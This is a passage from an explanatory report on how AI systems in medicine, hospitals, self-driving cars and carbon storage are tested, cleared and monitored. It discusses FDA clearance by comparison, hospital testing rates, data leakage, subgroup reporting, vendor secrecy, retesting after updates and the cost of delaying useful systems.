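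The count covers only what is visible in public records. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open every summary page, did not search systematically for unregistered studies and had no access to companies' internal tests. A trial that begins after clearance may be missing from the FDA's page, and the listed search terms might not find a trial like MASAI, because its main outcome was interval cancers. But even if the search missed nine out of ten patient-centred trials, only about 2% of the devices would have one. Some devices don't need a patient-centred trial, since measuring deaths would make little sense for software that only sharpens an image or outlines an organ. The study also has no comparison group of ordinary devices, so it can't show whether AI devices are less likely to have such trials.

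Evidence on accuracy is often limited too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 323 had a reported sample size (median 300), 31 had reported demographic details, and six had a randomised trial.

Hospitals can test a model themselves after buying it. A study published in *Health Affairs* in 2025 used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. According to the University of Minnesota, 61% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, added results from the following year's survey:

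| Hospitals that use predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models, 2023 | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| Tested all or most models, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Tested some or a few models, 2024 | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Didn't know, 2024 | 15% | 21% | 18% |

The *Health Affairs* figures come from the same 2023 survey as the first row, so the fair comparison for accuracy is between 63% and 71%. Only about 3% of hospitals said in 2024 that they had tested none of their models for accuracy. Most of the others that didn't report testing said they didn't know, which is worrying because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health software. About half of the hospitals responded, and the percentages don't measure how thorough the tests were.

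Hospitals have since adopted AI much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The study did not measure testing, so it is unclear whether testing has kept pace.

### Habits from research

Developers also learn from research papers what a normal evaluation looks like. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same source as the training data. Only 53 used data from elsewhere, 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or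 a similar measure of uncertainty. All 25 medical imaging papers used same-source data, and only four also tested on other data.

Hutchinson and colleagues accept this practice in research, since a shared test set is a reasonable way to compare learning methods. But a hospital that uses a research score to predict how a model will perform has to assume, among other things, that the test cases resemble its own patients, that all errors are equally harmful, and that it doesn't matter which patients the errors affect. These conference papers are several years old and a poor guide to what manufacturers do in private, but they show a habit that has to change when models are used in safety-critical settings.

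### Problems of method

To score a model, a tester needs to know the right answers, which in some fields come late or never. *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* (Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that help engineers store carbon dioxide underground. Injection lasts for decades and the gas has to stay there for centuries, so nobody can check a forecast of long-term leakage in time to use the result. Engineers can compare shorter-term forecasts, such as those of pressure in the rock, with measurements from working sites. The researchers also want a record of the data, model version and human approvals behind each recommendation, so that a regulator can trace a mistake. In medicine, the MASAI trial also used a result that was available sooner, counting interval cancers because waiting for deaths would have taken much longer.

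Testers also need to know which subgroup each case belongs to. Only nine of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found reported any subgroup results. Five gave results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. Missing labels can't be the main reason, since medical records nearly always include age and sex, and image files usually name the scanner. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring manufacturers to report subgroup results, which would fix much of the problem. It would not help with unsuspected shortcuts, and automatic labelling often failed on these in Delzer and Bender's tests.

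Rare cases are harder to supply. A group that makes up 5% of a 300-person test has 15 people, and if a third of them are ill, the tester must estimate the model's sensitivity for that group from five patients. Pooling cases from many hospitals would help, but the hospitals have to agree on what counts as the disease, and the sepsis studies showed how much can depend on that definition.

Car makers have plenty of recordings, but many of the images are nearly identical. If one video frame goes into the training data and the next into the test data, the model can score well by remembering the scene. Engineers call this data leakage. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), ten engineers at a car maker described how they deal with it. They generally understood the problem, but they tended to discover leaks by noticing an odd result, and rarely by using a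 dedicated tool. To prevent leaks, they relied mostly on experience and on colleagues sharing what they knew. One remedy is to divide the data by route, so that all images of a particular road go into either training or testing. This requires reliable records of where each image was taken, and the checks take a lot of resources on large collections.

Even with good data, someone has to decide what counts as a pass. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said they lacked requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another pointed out that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, gives acceptable fault rates for hardware but none for software. An engineer can follow the standard and still not know how often a pedestrian detector is allowed to fail.

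The pass mark is even less clear for checks on a model's reasoning. A hospital can demand 90% sensitivity, but heatmaps have no agreed equivalent. Explanation methods can also give conflicting results, as they did for the watermark on the cat and dog pictures, so two auditors using different methods could reach different conclusions about the same network.

Setting the pass mark for an experiment would avoid much of this difficulty. For instance, a hospital could require that adding a ruler to 300 skin images change no more than three diagnoses. Auditors could still disagree about which features to try, but the result of each trial would not depend on their choice of heatmap. The limit of three would still be a judgement about acceptable risk, as other safety limits are. Similarly, Heyn and colleagues recommend that developers relate confidence scores to measured performance before building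 a monitor around them.

Many of these checks take up experts' time. The counterfactual repairs by Delzer and Bender involve about 4,000 altered pictures per dataset, which a person would need around 33 hours to judge at half a minute each. A company that sells a device to hundreds of hospitals could probably afford this work, but a small hospital with one radiologist could not. The shortage of expert time therefore depends largely on who pays for the checks.

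### Access to the vendor's model

Some buyers can't examine a model because the supplier keeps the details secret. Four of the practitioners interviewed by Heyn and colleagues described their models as black boxes, and one gave a commercial reason, saying of the supplier, "they don't want to tell us". Engineers who don't know how a model tends to fail struggle to decide what a monitor should detect. The researchers advise companies to avoid restrictive intellectual-property terms. They know of no study measuring how much such terms hinder monitoring or a safety case, so the advice rests on a few engineers' experience.

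Hospitals often depend on their suppliers too. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 used models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to report local testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Better access to the models may be part of the reason, but these hospitals also have staff who can test them. Testing was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas test less, although their patients may be among the least like those in the training data.

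Vendor secrecy prevents only some of these checks. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model by comparing its scores with their own patients' records, without examining how it worked. Any hospital with the records and a competent analyst can do the same if its contract allows it. A hospital needs the vendor's help to inspect the model's internal values, retrain the model or find out whether the hospital's patients were in the training data. An outside assessor can do these checks under a confidentiality agreement, so the vendor would not have to reveal the model's internals and training data to every customer.

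### Approval by comparison, and who pays for trials

In the United States, the usual route to market also reduces the need for new evidence. A manufacturer can obtain 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (the predicate). Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 (96.7%) were cleared this way. This route saves manufacturers from repeating trials when little has changed, and many still do some testing. Among the AI devices for bone and joint surgery in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 68.6% had a reported analysis of past cases and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. The remaining 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and were cleared based on their similarity to a predicate.

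Abulibdeh and colleagues object that many predicates were never thoroughly tested, so the gap in evidence carries over from one generation of devices to the next. Small losses could also add up. Suppose a new device counts as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. After five generations, sensitivity could fall by ten points even though every device passed its comparison.

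A company has little financial reason to do more than the law requires. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors in medical start-ups value clearance far more than proof of benefit. Insurers may pay for a cleared device without evidence that it improves outcomes. A trial is expensive and might show that the product doesn't work. If the trial succeeds, a competitor may be able to get its own device cleared by citing the tested one as a predicate, without paying for a trial. The researchers want insurers to link payment to demonstrated benefit, which would make a successful trial worth more to the company that ran it.

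They also propose that regulators require evidence in three stages:

1. Before clearance, manufacturers test the device on varied past data and report demographic details.
2. Around the time of clearance, they run a prospective study with at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work.
3. After clearance, they run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes such as death or readmission.

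The order makes sense, but the same sample sizes won't suit every device. If MASAI had included only 2,000 women, each group would have had about two interval cancers, far too few for a useful comparison. A trial of 2,000 intensive care patients would have a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 15%. If all 1,357 devices needed a separate third-stage trial of 2,000 patients, the trials would need 2.7 million patients in total. Regulators would have to decide which devices could do enough harm or good to justify a trial.

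### Testing again after every update

A manufacturer may have to repeat a thorough test soon after completing it. The MASAI trial began enrolling women in April 2021, and its main result, for version 1.7.0 of the software, appeared in 2026. Abulibdeh and colleagues say companies avoid trials partly because the tested version may be obsolete by the time the results arrive.

Engineers in the car industry describe the same problem on a shorter timescale. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers. They conclude that companies update software faster than they can recertify it, which leaves a backlog of unverified behaviour. The written requirements also fall behind, so a test may check what an earlier version was supposed to do. New cameras or radars add more work, because engineers have to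 recalibrate the software that combines their signals. One interviewee said that Euro NCAP's crash-safety tests used to be the only ones to consider, but now each country adjusts them. A company with three sets of sensors and ten national test programmes could have 30 combinations to check after every update. The interviews don't show how large the backlog is or whether it has caused accidents.

Developers can automate some of this work. They can store a set of difficult cases, run every new version on them and investigate any answer that has changed. This takes little effort, but developers also need new cases because they may gradually adapt the model to the ones they reuse. The FDA's change control plans address the legal side by having the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the tests before the update exists. Neither measure shows whether patients do better with the new version.

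Monitoring can catch some of what these tests miss, but it takes work too. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 machine-learning practitioners, 70% of whom had encountered problems with systems in use. Respondents reported that monitoring tools were hard to connect to their systems, stored data took up a lot of space, alarm thresholds were difficult to choose, and frequent alarms wore people out. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, which may have nobody to spare for monitoring. Many wanted tools that could generate monitors automatically.

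Naveed and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use were not monitored at all. US hospitals seem to do better, with 58% monitoring all or most of their predictive models. The comparison is rough because only 12% of the 91 respondents had worked in healthcare, and many of the others may have worked on systems that can't injure anyone.

### What delay costs

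Every check takes time, and people may come to harm while a useful system is delayed. Waymo's crash record allows a rough estimate of that harm. Its taxis have had about one fewer crash involving serious injury or death per 5 million miles than the company would expect from human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have had about ten more such crashes over the roughly 50 million miles that the fleet covered between March and June 2026.

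That estimate relies on hindsight. Before the taxis had built up a record, nobody could know whether keeping them off the road would cause ten extra crashes or prevent some. A small early fleet limits the damage if the software is worse than human drivers, but it takes longer to show that the software is better.

In breast screening, the harm from waiting is much less certain. Suppose a programme that screens 100,000 women a year postpones AI support by one year. MASAI's results give a best estimate of 21 more interval cancers from the delay, but the trial's margin of error ranges from 62 more to 32 fewer, so postponing might even be safer. The programme would also miss the 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work, which might matter more where radiologists are scarce.

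A study cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 6% of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The early recalls suggest that some faults were already present when the devices went on sale, and more testing might have found them. But products can be recalled without anyone having been hurt. Waymo's school bus recall, for instance, followed no reported collisions. The recall rate therefore can't be compared directly with the cancers or crashes that a delay might cause.

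The checks also take very different amounts of time. Once the test cases are ready, a developer needs only days to remove the images from a set of questions, swap the markers on X-rays or score each scanner separately. A hospital can run a model in the background for a few months without showing staff the results, as the Boston-area hospitals did with the sepsis alarm. The MASAI trial took more than four years. Delay is therefore a strong objection to requiring a long outcome trial before any patient can benefit, but a weak objection to the quicker tests.

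Abulibdeh and colleagues propose running the largest trials after clearance, so the trials need not delay a device's release. But a company already selling its device has little reason to finish a trial that might count against it. Insurers could pay a provisional price until the trial results are available, or regulators could let the clearance expire if the company doesn't deliver them.
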